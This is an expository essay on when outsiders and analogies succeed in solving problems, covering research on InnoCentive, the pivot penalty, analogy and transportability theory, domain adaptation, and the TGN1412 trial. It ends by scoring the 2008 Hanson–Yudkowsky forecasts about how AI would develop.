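In *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009) studied InnoCentive, a website where companies offer prizes for solutions to problems from their laboratories. During the study, 26 firms posted 166 problems, most of which their own scientists had already tried to solve, sometimes for years. People from outside the firms solved 49 of them, or almost 30%.

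Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed the people who had submitted solutions and received 320 complete replies, 39 of them from winners. They asked each person to rate how far the problem was from their own field, on a scale from 1 (inside it) to 7 (outside it). Each step further away raised the odds of winning by 3.3%, after controlling for factors such as hours worked. The effect is small, and its margin of error reaches roughly to zero.

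Women who submitted a solution were also more likely to win than men. Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest that women whom the scientific establishment had marginalized approached problems differently. They also point out that women may submit only when they are surer of their answer. Only seven of the winners in the survey were women, so this is weak evidence.

Almost three-quarters of the winners said they had based their solution at least partly on earlier work by themselves or others. Jeppesen and Lakhani mention a physicist who solved a chemical engineering problem for another firm by applying principles of electromagnetism. The chemists had not solved the problem, but it evidently had something in common with problems that physicists knew.

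These contests favored outsiders in two ways. First, the companies' own experts had already solved the problems they could, so those posted on the website were ones on which the usual methods had failed. Second, people chose which problems to attempt. An average of 241 people read the full description of each problem, but only about ten submitted anything. A physicist who saw nothing familiar in a chemistry problem could skip it. The results therefore describe outsiders who thought they had an answer to a problem that insiders had failed to solve.

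### Skaters, roofers and carpenters

In *Integrating Problem Solvers from Analogous Markets in New Product Ideation*, Franke, Poetz and Schreier (2014) ran a more even comparison. They asked carpenters, roofers and inline skaters how to improve safety equipment that people dislike wearing, such as carpenters' masks, roofers' belts and skaters' pads. Each group proposed ideas for its own equipment and for the other two groups' equipment, so everyone was both an insider and an outsider.

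People's ideas were more novel when they were working on someone else's equipment, but those ideas were less ready to use. The gain in novelty was especially large among the most novel ideas, and it was larger when the equipment was for an activity further from their own.

A roofer presumably doesn't know which changes would get in a skater's way, so they can suggest some that a skater would dismiss. Some of those suggestions will be good, but the experiment doesn't show how many, because the researchers had judges rate the ideas and did not build and sell the products.

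### How insiders judge new ideas

Insiders usually decide which ideas get money, so it matters whether they are too hard on unfamiliar ones. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested this during a real competition for medical research grants. Each of 142 evaluators scored 15 proposals randomly assigned from a pool of 150, which gave 2,130 scores.

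Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own specialty. The second result counts against the idea that experts simply favor their own kind of work. When experts know a subject well, they may see more faults in a proposal, and some of those faults may be fatal.

The experiment shows that the choice of judge matters. Someone who knows less about a field may rate a proposal to bring in a method from another field more highly. But the experiment can't show whether the experts were too harsh or the others too lenient, because nobody knew which proposals would have succeeded.

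In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied how insiders affect newcomers by examining the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After a scientist's death, their collaborators published less in the subfield. Other scientists published about 8.6% more there on average, compared with similar subfields whose eminent scientists had lived, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited.

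*The Social Abduction of Science* (2021) argues that the deaths of star scientists lowered barriers to relevant ideas from outsiders. Azoulay and his coauthors thought that newcomers had mostly been reluctant to challenge a living leader. On either explanation, some good ideas had apparently gone unpublished or untried. But this study counted anyone who had not worked with the star as an "outsider", which could easily include a biologist from a neighboring laboratory.

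### Expeditions into distant fields

Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, used a much larger set of papers, including about ten million in biomedicine, to study where surprising and successful research comes from. They compared unusual careers, unusual teams and what they call expeditions, in which researchers publish for an audience far from the fields they have published in before.

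The most surprising expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be among the 10% most cited that year. Unusual careers and teams were also associated with success, but less strongly. Patents showed no clear link between expeditions and success, and Shi and Evans attribute this to inventors crossing between subjects all the time.

Shi and Evans could study only papers that had passed peer review. If reviewers are harder on outsiders, as they suspect, the outsiders' papers that get through will tend to be the better ones. They also ranked each paper against others from the same year, regardless of field, so a statistician who starts publishing in a heavily cited branch of medicine might seem more successful because doctors cite more papers.

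### The pivot penalty

The largest study of researchers who change direction points the other way. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, measured how far each new paper was from its author's recent work by comparing the journals it cited. The formula is

pivot = 1 − (r · R) / (|r| |R|)

where R lists how many times the author cited each journal in the previous three years, and r does the same for the new paper. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. A pivot of 0 means that the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions, and a pivot of 1 means that it cites none of the old ones.

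Suppose a chemist has cited journal A 30 times and journal B 40 times. Her next paper cites A three times, B not at all, and a biology journal four times. The pivot is 1 − (30 × 3)/(50 × 5) = 0.64. The median for ordinary papers in 2020 was 0.60, so most researchers change the mix of journals they cite a good deal.

Papers closest to their authors' past work were among the top 5% by citations in their field and year 7.4% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the most distant papers. Patents showed a smaller drop, from 8.0% to 3.8%. The version *Nature* published in 2025 covered 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents, according to Nature Asia.

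The penalty for changing direction was smaller but still large when Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because weaker researchers change direction more often. The papers closest to a researcher's earlier work were 2.1 percentage points more likely to be hits than the rest of their papers, and the most distant were 1.8 points less likely. The penalty appeared in 93% of the 154 fields and has grown over the past five decades.

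People may also change direction because their old work has stopped going well. To address this, Hill and colleagues studied researchers who had cited a paper that a journal later retracted. These researchers moved further from their previous work than similar researchers who had cited other papers, and their share of hits fell by 0.4 percentage points. For those who had relied on the retracted paper more than once, it fell by 0.7 points. This is good evidence, though someone who has just lost the basis for their research might do worse even without changing direction.

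COVID-19 gave thousands of scientists a reason to change direction at once. The median pivot for papers about the disease was 0.82. The papers were too recent for citation counts, so the researchers judged them by the past success of the journals that accepted them. COVID-19 papers did better than others on average because interest in the pandemic was high. But the 45% that were furthest from their authors' past work did worse than papers on other subjects with a median or smaller pivot.

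### Is the penalty only prejudice?

The biologist C. Brandon Ogbunu, in Undark's *The Many Perils of the 'Pivot Penalty'*, sees the result as a sign that scientists ignore good work by people they don't recognize. He once helped study how the pandemic affected the makeup of the US prison population, and a colleague told him the work was very cool but had no obvious connection to his expertise. Ogbunu accepts that the penalty comes partly from the difficulty of learning a new field.

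Hill and colleagues tried to separate the two. When the same researcher published in the same journal, and so for much the same readers, the penalty was a little over a quarter less steep. Reputation probably explains some of the penalty, but most of it remained. It was nearly as strong for young researchers, who have less of a reputation to lose. It also appeared in stock prices, though investors are unlikely to know or care which journals an inventor used to read. A company's stock rose less when it received a patent far from its inventors' earlier work, and the most distant patents were worth 29% less than the closest ones.

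Earlier research had found that the most successful papers combine mostly conventional sources with a few unusual ones. Papers by people who had moved a long way had plenty of unusual combinations but lacked the conventional ones, which suggests why they did worse. This fits the idea that outsiders don't know about the differences that would cancel a similarity, because people learn such differences from a field's ordinary literature. Working with new coauthors did not remove the penalty, which is surprising if a coauthor could supply the missing knowledge.

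Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report a reviewer's criticisms of the working paper by Hill and colleagues. The reviewer thought it had neglected the benefits of changing direction and other possible explanations, such as when the rewards arrive and what journals prefer. The reviewer also questioned using journals to measure distance. Hill and colleagues had checked some of this, and got similar results when they used fields instead of journals or counted citations over different periods. They can't rule out benefits that citations don't measure, such as when a newcomer's failed paper gives an insider a good idea.

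The formula also doesn't measure whether a researcher used an analogy. A chemist who abandons chemistry and learns biology from scratch gets a high pivot score, while one who takes her usual methods into a biology journal may get a lower score because she still cites the chemistry literature. Shi and Evans would nonetheless count the second chemist's paper as an expedition. This may explain some of the disagreement between the two studies, since people would plausibly do better when they take something useful with them.

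### Changing fields at the start of a career

Doctoral students who changed fields did no better than other students in one study, even though young people might find the change easier because they have fewer habits to unlearn. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, examined 171,347 applications for doctoral programs at a large American university, 38.5% of them from people changing subject. Among applicants with similar grades and backgrounds, those who made an average-sized change were 5.3% less likely to be admitted. Field-switchers who enrolled were about 11% less likely to graduate at any given time. They published no more papers than other students, and their papers were no more highly cited. They were also no more common in the top fifth of each class than one would expect.

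Experience in one field may help scientists who move to another. According to *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, the most productive scientists change topics less than others during their first 12 years and more afterwards. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* describes a similar pattern, in which specialists' papers get more citations but the advantage shrinks over a career. Perhaps someone who has mastered one field has more to bring to the next, or perhaps successful scientists are freer to choose what they work on.

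Expertise in one field does not always help a person solve problems in another. The physicist Richard Feynman spent a sabbatical in 1959–1960 in Max Delbrück's biology laboratory. *The Social Abduction of Science* recounts that he learned the vocabulary and the delicate laboratory work but found his way of solving physics problems not much use there. Delbrück had also trained as a physicist and won a Nobel Prize for his work on viruses that infect bacteria, but he had been working on biology for more than twenty years by the time Feynman arrived.

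### One outsider or a hundred

The pivot penalty describes average results, while a contest depends on its best entry. A university that is about to hire one person wants to know how well the average candidate will do. A company with an unsolved problem needs only one good answer, however many people fail to find it.

Suppose an insider has a 10% chance of solving a problem and each outsider has a 1% chance. The insider is clearly the better person to hire. But if a hundred outsiders try independently, the probability that at least one succeeds is

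1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A hundred insiders would do even better if they worked independently. But there may be only a few, and if they all learned the same method, they will tend to fail on the same problems.

Past failures also make the insiders' method look less promising. Say there is a 50% chance that it suits the problem, and that each team using it then has a 50% chance of success. The first team has a 25% chance. If three teams fail, the probability that the method suits the problem at all falls to

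(0.5 × 0.5³) / (0.5 × 0.5³ + 0.5) ≈ 0.11

The fourth team's chance is therefore less than 6%. An outsider whose different method has a 10% chance was a poor choice at first but is now the better one. Most of InnoCentive's problems had reached this stage before anyone posted them.

Outsiders do not make up for failing more often by producing more of the biggest successes. Hill and colleagues found that papers far from their authors' past work were even scarcer among the top 0.1% by citations than among the top 5%. We remember John Harrison, the carpenter and clockmaker whose clocks let sailors find their longitude when Isaac Newton had expected the answer to come from astronomy, but not the many other people who sent in ideas for the same prize. Astronomers also found a workable method, which sailors used for decades because good clocks were expensive.

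InnoCentive's solvers submitted about 1,640 solutions, of which 75 won. The losing solvers in the survey had spent an average of 33 hours each, so if they were typical, the losing submissions took more than 50,000 hours of unpaid work. This was a bargain for the companies, which had to read only about ten submissions per problem and paid only for the ones they wanted.

### Hits and false alarms

The resources needed to check an idea also determine whose judgment about similarities is more useful. Suppose people have proposed 100 similarities between a new problem and old ones, and 10 are real. An outsider and an insider each choose which ones to accept.

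| | Real similarities accepted (of 10) | False ones accepted (of 90) | Share of accepted ones that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 9 | 45 | 17% |
| Insider | 4 | 4 | 50% |

The outsider sees at least five real similarities that the insider discounts, but the insider is right that most of the outsider's analogies are worthless. Both could keep believing that experience had proved them right, because the outsider remembers the nine successes and the insider remembers the 45 mistakes.

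Let V be the value of finding a real similarity and c the cost of testing one. Testing everything the outsider accepts is worth 9V − 54c on balance, and testing everything the insider accepts is worth 4V − 8c. The outsider's list is better when

9V − 54c > 4V − 8c, or c < 5V/46

So the outsider is the better guide if a test costs between 1/46 (about 2%) and about 11% of what a success is worth. If a test costs less than that, it is best to test all 100. If it costs more, the insider is the better guide, until the cost passes half of what a success is worth and neither list is worth testing.

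With a success worth $46,000, the results are:

| Cost of one test | Test all 100 | Test the outsider's 54 | Test the insider's 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $410,000 | $387,000 | $180,000 |
| $2,000 | $260,000 | $306,000 | $168,000 |
| $10,000 | −$540,000 | −$126,000 | $104,000 |
| $30,000 | −$2,540,000 | −$1,206,000 | −$56,000 |

A programmer who can test an idea in five minutes should therefore listen to almost anybody, but a hospital that would need a two-year trial should give more weight to its specialists, especially since a false analogy could also hurt patients. The specialists will sometimes reject a treatment that would have worked, and nobody will find out because it won't be tested.

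The calculation assumes that one has to choose between the two lists. It is often easier to show the outsider's list to the insider and ask what difference would make each analogy fail. "Medicine is not warfare" doesn't answer this, because it doesn't explain why weak rays could not meet at a tumor. But an insider who says that arteries, unlike pipes, widen has named a specific difference that the plumber can check.

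Suppose the insider can name a difference that rules out 36 of the outsider's 45 false similarities and none of the nine real ones. That leaves 18 to test, half of them real. At $10,000 a test, this shorter list is worth $234,000, more than twice as much as the insider's own list. Real insiders may not be this good at explaining their objections, and if they also persuade the outsider to drop five real similarities, the advantage disappears.

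## How can one tell when old answers stop transferring?

Any two cases differ in many ways, but most of the differences don't matter. Philosophers of science have long tried to say which ones do, and statisticians have turned part of the answer into formulas. Their tests can show where an old answer is likely to fail in a new setting, or what someone would have to find out before relying on it, but they can't prove that it will work.

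### Which similarities count

In the 1960s the philosopher Mary Hesse analyzed scientific analogies using terms from the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy consists of the features two cases are known to share, and the negative analogy of their known differences. The neutral analogy consists of the features of the old case that nobody has yet checked in the new one. Someone who reasons by analogy predicts that the new case will also have some of these unchecked features.

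In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, including its color, its crooked path and its power to melt metal. He knew that pointed metal attracted laboratory electricity, but not whether it attracted lightning. "Let the experiment be made," he wrote, and in 1752 French experimenters drew sparks from a tall pointed rod during a storm.

A list like Franklin's shows how much remains unchecked, but counting the similarities can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the example of microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggest that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold makes life harder, so the microbes are a better reason to expect life on early Mars, even though it was less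 like Antarctica.

Hesse therefore required a causal connection between the shared features and the predicted one, and no known difference in anything essential. This is a little too strict. Franklin knew of no causal link between his twelve properties and the pull of pointed metal, and he was right anyway. Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, proposes two looser conditions:

1. In the old case, there is a clear link between the features the two cases share and the feature one wants to predict. The link may be a cause, a proof or a strong statistical connection.
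2. There is some reason to think the same link could hold in the new case, and no known difference that would break it.

For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with the same perimeter. One might guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area. Bartha's advice is to look at why the first result is true. If a rectangle has sides a and b, fixing the perimeter fixes a + b, and two positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. The same is true of three numbers. A box has faces of area ab, bc and ca, and fixing its surface area fixes their sum. Their product is

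ab · bc · ca = (abc)²

which is the square of the volume. The volume is therefore largest when the three areas are equal, and the box is then a cube. Boxes and rectangles differ in many ways, but the proof doesn't depend on any of them.

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid made a much weaker argument. He suggested that other planets might have life because, like the Earth, they orbit the Sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. But nobody had shown that life on Earth depended much on the Moon.

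An analogy can also meet both conditions and still be wrong. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought that atoms gave off light much as tuning forks give off sound. They understood why vibrating objects produce regular series of notes, and they knew of nothing that would stop atoms from behaving the same way. They therefore searched the colors of light from hot gases for the same regular series. In 1881 the physicist Arthur Schuster found that the colors fitted such series no better than expected by chance. The explanation came from quantum theory decades later. Bartha's second condition covers only known differences, so it protects people least when they know little about the new case.

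### Comparing mechanisms

One way to find unknown differences is to ask how the old result came about and check each step in the new setting. This can also show that an old failure may not transfer. In the 1970s the Japanese biochemist Akira Endo discovered compactin, a drug that blocks an enzyme the body needs to make cholesterol. It had almost no effect on blood cholesterol in rats, and Endo's employer, Sankyo, nearly abandoned it. Endo kept studying the drug and found that the rats' livers responded by making more of the enzyme, which canceled its effect. This suggested that the drug would work in animals that did not respond this way, and it did lower cholesterol in dogs and monkeys. Compactin was the first statin, a class of drugs that millions of people now take to prevent heart disease.

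The philosopher Daniel Steel turned this kind of reasoning into a method called comparative process tracing. Russo (2009) explains in *Comparative process tracing* that researchers first learn how a cause produces its effect in a population they can study. They then compare that population with the one they want to draw conclusions about, at the stages of the process where the two are most likely to differ.

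Steel wanted to avoid a problem called the extrapolator's circle. To know that a result carries over to a new setting, one has to know that the setting is similar enough to the old one. But someone who knew that much about the new setting might already know the answer there and not need the old result.

Steel's solution is to look for bottlenecks. Suppose a poison changes the liver so that it releases a by-product, and the poison can damage cells only through that by-product. Researchers can then measure the by-product in people and check that it damages human cells, without comparing everything the liver did beforehand.

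Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison from mold that causes liver cancer in several kinds of animal. People exposed to it also had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. Comparing how animals and people break down the poison helped settle whether aflatoxin contributed to the human cancers.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, notes that this was an unusually favorable case, because people had already been exposed and fallen ill. Someone predicting the effect of a new policy or drug can't look for signs of the mechanism at work, because nothing has triggered it yet. The method is therefore better at explaining what has happened than at predicting the effects of something nobody has tried.

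The new setting may also contain an extra mechanism. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* calls this masking. Two animals may process a drug the same way, but in one of them the drug may also trigger a second process that cancels or reverses the benefit. Comparing the shared process more carefully will not reveal the second one.

Regulators have nevertheless moved in Steel's direction. When they have no data on a chemical, they often predict its toxicity from similar chemicals. Hartung and Rovida write in *Mechanistic read-across comes of age* that experts used to rely mostly on similar chemical structure and now also have to document how the chemicals act in the body. Someone who had documented how Lenat's acids act would have known when lye could replace lime.

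### When only the mix of cases changes

Sometimes an old result fails in a new place simply because the place has more of the difficult cases. This is the easiest kind of failure to fix. Suppose a surgical method succeeds in 80% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones. At a local clinic, where 75% of cases are easy, it succeeds

0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 30% = 67.5%

of the time. A specialist hospital, where only 20% of cases are easy, should expect

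0.20 × 80% + 0.80 × 30% = 40%

The surgeons there may think that the method has stopped working, although it works exactly as well as before on each type of patient.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, explain when this correction is legitimate. They imagine a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results doctors want to use in New York, where people are older. If the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities, then

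P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z)

P refers to Los Angeles and P\* to New York. The outcome is y, the treatment is x, and z is a person's age group. do(x) means that doctors assign the treatment, as in an experiment, rather than letting people choose it. The formula weights the result for each age group in Los Angeles by that group's share of New York's population.

In the terms used earlier, patients of the same type have to be exchangeable between the two places, even though the places as a whole are not. If the specialist hospital's patients also take drugs that slow healing, the method might succeed in only 50% of easy cases and 10% of hard ones. Its true success rate there would be

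0.20 × 50% + 0.80 × 10% = 18%

Reweighting would still predict 40%. That is closer than 67.5%, but it is more than twice the true rate.

Researchers can know how two places differ and still not know whether to reweight a result from one before applying it to the other. Pearl and Bareinboim suppose that researchers recorded how well people spoke the language but not how old they were. Language skill does not change the treatment's effect, but it tends to go with age. If New Yorkers have different language skills because they learn the language younger, the overall result from Los Angeles applies unchanged. If the skills differ because New Yorkers are older, the result needs correcting. The language data could be identical in both cases, so the researchers cannot decide by analyzing them statistically and have to know why the cities differ.

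To make such knowledge explicit, Pearl and Bareinboim draw what they call a selection diagram:

1. Draw an arrow from each cause to its effect.
2. Add a square pointing to anything that might come about differently in the new setting.
3. Work out whether one can calculate the answer from the old experiment together with observations of the new setting.

A square pointing to the type of case means that the mix of cases may differ, which the surgeon can correct by reweighting the old results. A square pointing to the patient's recovery means that the same operation may have a different effect on the same type of patient. The old results are then not enough unless the surgeon can learn that effect some other way. If every variable has a square pointing to it, the old experiment is no help.

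*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure that carries out the third step for any such diagram. Its result depends on the diagram being right, and leaving out a square means assuming that something works the same way in both places. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that drawing such a diagram takes more knowledge than drawing one for a single setting.

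They also suggest why researchers so often avoid such claims. Researchers who state the assumptions under which a result would carry over give others something to check, but they also invite criticism. Listing the ways it might fail to carry over looks careful, even though it gives others nothing to check.

Khosrowi distinguishes three levels at which two populations can differ. They may have a different mix of cases, the same causes may have stronger or weaker effects, or the causes may connect in different ways. Reweighting corrects only for differences in the mix. For example, extra tutoring might help pupils learn in one school but lower marks in another, where classmates mock anyone who needs it. Adjusting for the number of pupils with tutors would then make the forecast worse.

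### A limit on the error in a new setting

Computer scientists face the same problem when a program learns from one set of examples and people use it on another. A spam filter that learned from some people's email may have to sort the email of a new user. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how many more mistakes it can make:

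error on new cases ≤ error on old cases + difference between the two sets + λ

The difference measures how unlike the old and new messages are. Any two rules the filter might have learned disagree about some share of the old messages and some share of the new ones. The difference is the largest gap between those two shares for any pair of rules. People can estimate it without knowing which of the new messages are spam. In practice, they train a second program to tell old messages from new ones, and the better it does, the more the two sets differ.

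The last term, λ, belongs to the single rule that does best on both sets together. It is that rule's error on the old cases plus its error on the new ones. The proof compares the filter with this best rule:

1. On new messages, the filter's error is at most the best rule's error plus the share of messages on which the two disagree.
2. They can disagree more often about new messages than about old ones, but only by as much as the difference between the sets.
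3. On old messages, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the share is at most the sum of their errors.

Adding these up gives the limit. If the filter gets 3% of old messages wrong, the difference is 5% and λ is 3%, it will get at most 11% of the new messages wrong. (In practice there is a further allowance for having only a sample of messages.)

Now suppose the new user runs a shop and wants to read the advertisements that everyone else calls spam. Advertisements make up 40% of the messages, and the two sets of email are otherwise alike, so the difference between them is zero. But any rule that is right about an advertisement for the old users is wrong about it for the shopkeeper, so λ is at least 40%. The filter could get 43% of the shopkeeper's email wrong.

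To discover this, one has to ask the shopkeeper which of the new messages are spam, because reading the old and new messages is not enough. Ben-David and colleagues note that anyone with enough answers from the new setting to estimate λ accurately would not need the old rule. This is the extrapolator's circle again, since one cannot establish from old cases alone that a rule will transfer. People can still assume that λ is small if they have a good reason.

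Ben-David and colleagues trained programs to tell good product reviews from bad ones, on the assumption that one rule should suit all products, since "excellent" is praise for any of them. The old cases were Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods, and the new cases were reviews of clothes. The programs made more mistakes when the old reviews were less like the new ones, as the theory predicts. But for books and DVDs, the measured difference alone was well over 50%, so the formula could not guarantee better results than tossing a coin. The formula is more useful for comparing possible sources of old cases than for predicting the number of mistakes.

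The theory also suggests when to stop using old cases. In an example based on the reviews, the number of new outcomes at which this happens is

1,601 / 0.715² ≈ 3,130

where 1,601 measures how complicated the rules are and 0.715 is the total of the difference and λ. With more new outcomes than this, it is better to ignore the old ones, even if there are infinitely many of them. If the two sets were half as far apart, the old cases would remain useful until there were about 12,500 new ones. Someone facing a problem for the first time has no new outcomes at all, and so has to use the old cases despite having no guarantee that they apply.

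### Hiding past breakthroughs

People can test a rule of thumb on past surprises. They choose a date, write down the rule as it stood then, and apply it to later cases. For example, anyone following the rule "drop a drug that does nothing in rats" would have rejected the first statin.

One miss does not show that a rule is bad, so the test should include ordinary failures as well as breakthroughs. On breakthroughs alone, a rule that accepts every idea would get a perfect score. The test should also account for how serious each mistake is. A rule that rightly rejected 199 useless drugs and wrongly rejected a statin would be right 99.5% of the time, but a company might gladly have paid to test the other 199 again in dogs to avoid missing the statin.

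Hindsight makes it too easy to say when old answers stop transferring. In *The Outside View's Domain*, Phaecrinon thinks he could have foreseen that writing a textbook takes longer than Christmas shopping. Plato replies that the first textbook author in history would have argued the opposite, expecting to finish early because an author controls the work on a book, while nobody can control the crowds in the shops. Both arguments sound reasonable to someone who doesn't know the answer. A safer test is to give people disguised cases they don't recognize, as Green and Armstrong did with most of the conflicts they studied.

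The test also relies on what Lenat called stability, because a new kind of cause may produce the next surprise.

### Counting the comparisons that disagree

Another check is to list every reference class that a reasonable person might choose and compare their predictions. If five classes all put the chance of success between 60% and 80%, the choice among them hardly matters. If they range from 5% to 90%, an average of about 50% hides the fact that nobody knows which past cases are relevant.

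It helps to choose the reference classes before looking up their outcomes, and to drop any for which nobody can suggest a shared cause. This prevents people from adding classes until they get the forecast they want, though it won't end an argument like the one between Yudkowsky and Hanson.

Disagreements among cases can also show where to look for a difference that matters. In 1913 a Russian researcher reported that rabbits developed clogged arteries when he fed them cholesterol. Other researchers got the same result in several other species but not in rats or dogs. Agreement among very different animals made it less likely that the effect was peculiar to rabbits, and the exceptions gave researchers a reason to ask what was different about rats and dogs.

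Agreement among forecasts is weaker evidence when their reference classes have a lot in common. Ten forecasts based on ten similar companies may all leave out the same cause.

### Running a cheap trial

Franklin's advice to make the experiment is often the best. It is also the only check here that produces outcomes from the new setting, and the error limit shows that those outcomes are necessary. Hanson's suggestion of testing ideas close to home is a substitute when such a trial is impossible.

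Before the US government auctioned broadcasting licenses in 1994, experimenters tested several auction designs with volunteers in laboratories. Russo reports that the design the government chose worked as expected in the real auction. The trials cost very little compared with the value of the licenses, and a badly designed auction would have been hard to undo.

A small trial can easily miss a rare disaster. If nothing goes wrong in ten attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, because

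(1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

so a method that bad would still get through ten attempts about one time in twenty. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, one needs about 300 attempts without a failure.

A small trial can also miss problems that appear only at full scale. Smaller classes improved reading scores in an experiment in Tennessee in the 1980s. When California reduced class sizes statewide in 1996, it ran short of qualified teachers and classrooms. Trying the idea in a few Californian schools first would not have revealed this, because a few schools could have found all the teachers they needed.

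### A drug that was safe in monkeys

In March 2006 six volunteers in London became the first people to receive TGN1412, an antibody that activates white blood cells called T cells. Its developers hoped it would treat autoimmune diseases and cancer. They had tested it on two species of macaque monkey, whose T cells carry a receptor with the same outer part as the human one, and found a dose that did no visible harm. The volunteers got one five-hundredth of that dose.

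Suppose someone had applied the tests the day before, using only what people knew at the time.

1. **Analogy.** The drug works by attaching to the receptor, so there was a clear link between the shared feature and the predicted response. No obvious difference stood in the way. The drug passes, although a great deal about the two immune systems remained unchecked.
2. **Mechanism.** The developers had compared the point where the drug attaches. Steel would have told them to look further along, at which cells carry the receptor and what those cells do next. The comparison was unfinished.
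3. **Reweighting.** Dividing the dose by 500 allows for people being more sensitive than monkeys, but assumes that they respond in the same way. Nobody had good grounds for leaving out the square that points to the immune response, so the monkey results did not justify the forecast.
4. **Error limit.** Anyone can tell a monkey from a person, so the difference is as large as it can be, and there were no human outcomes for estimating λ. There is no guarantee. But this is true whenever people try a drug for the first time, so it says nothing about TGN1412 in particular.
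5. **Past surprises.** In 1993 a hepatitis drug called fialuridine killed five of the fifteen patients in a trial, although animal tests had not revealed the danger. The rule "safe in animals, safe in people" would have missed it.
6. **Reference classes.** Most first trials in people do no serious harm. But muromonab, an antibody that also activates T cells, had been known since the 1980s to make them release a flood of signaling chemicals in transplant patients. The two comparisons disagree badly.
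7. **Cheap trial.** The obvious one was to give a single volunteer the drug and wait a day.

The results in monkeys were not enough to go on, and the developers should have started with one person and a much smaller dose. Instead, the six men received the drug about ten minutes apart, too quickly for a reaction in the first man to prevent the last from being dosed. All six soon became critically ill as their immune systems released large amounts of the same kind of chemicals. They survived, but one lost toes and parts of his fingers.

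*Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* describes a likely explanation that researchers published in 2010. The type of cell that drove the reaction carries the receptor in people but not in the monkeys. The drug did in people what it had done in monkeys but also set off a second process, so this was a case of masking. The analogy test did not detect it, and comparing mechanisms would have revealed it only if someone had thought to examine that type of cell.

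Testing the drug on human blood cells in a dish might not have helped either. British government scientists later found that the cells reacted strongly when the antibody was fixed to a surface, but hardly at all when it floated in the liquid. The comparison with muromonab, which required no new experiment, was the clearest warning.

It is easy to judge a case correctly once it is famous for going wrong. Researchers applying the same tests would also have been cautious about many drugs that turned out to be harmless, but this would have delayed them by only a few days. In 2007, European regulators recommended that researchers leave time between dosing the first volunteers in risky trials. When researchers in Russia later tried TGN1412 again, they began with a thousandth of the London dose and raised it gradually, and no volunteer had the same reaction.

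## How well has precedent predicted the course of AI?

Hindsight is less of a problem with AI forecasts, because people on both sides of the dispute over precedent wrote theirs down years in advance. Some of the forecast dates have now passed, so we can compare those forecasts with what happened.

### Scoring the 2008 debate

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what kind of machine would first match people at most mental work. Hanson thought it would probably be a brain emulation, a detailed computer model made from a scan of a particular person's brain. Such a model could work even if no one understood how people think. Yudkowsky expected programmers to build AI directly once they understood intelligence well enough.

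Yudkowsky was right that AI would come before brain emulation, but mostly wrong about how it would be built. Emulation is still far behind. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has roughly 86 billion. Developers build today's AI by training neural networks, which are webs of simple units loosely modeled on brain cells, on enormous amounts of text, and nobody fully understands how the resulting systems work. Yudkowsky had criticized people who hoped to get intelligence this way.

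Hanson did better on a related question. In "I Heart Cyc," a chapter of his debate with Yudkowsky, he defends Cyc, a later project of Lenat's in which people entered common-sense facts into a computer by hand. Lenat had concluded that AI learned slowly because it had so little knowledge. Today's language models do have a great deal of knowledge, but they learned it from text that people had written for other reasons.

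The two men also disagreed about whether one project would leap ahead of all the others. Hanson listed conditions that should keep the winner of a technological race close to its rivals, such as many competitors, shared standards and leaks of information between competitors. He thought farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier innovations mainly because information had begun to leak more easily. Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity," meaning how quickly a competitor's output makes that competitor better. He thought differences in recursivity partly explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not.

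So far, events look more like Hanson's account. AI has improved over many years and at several companies, and an early lead in sales did not last. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year in late 2025, well ahead of Anthropic's, but by September 2026 Anthropic's was around $65 billion. However, Yudkowsky expected the leap to begin only when AI could do much of the work of improving itself, and then to take weeks or hours. Companies are only now approaching that point, so his prediction could still prove right.

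### Poor forecasts on both sides

Hanson's worst forecast was about the pace of AI progress. By 2012 he had asked AI researchers how far their specialty had come toward human ability in the previous 20 years, and they typically answered 5% to 10%. At that rate, getting all the way to human ability would take 200 to 400 years, so Hanson expected AI to take centuries and emulations to come sooner.

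This was a very pure use of the outside view, and it now looks badly wrong. Hanson had asked researchers about separate specialties, such as translation and vision, each with its own methods and its own history of slow progress. Neural networks then improved most of them within a few years. The researchers may have described the past quite accurately, but the cause of progress changed.

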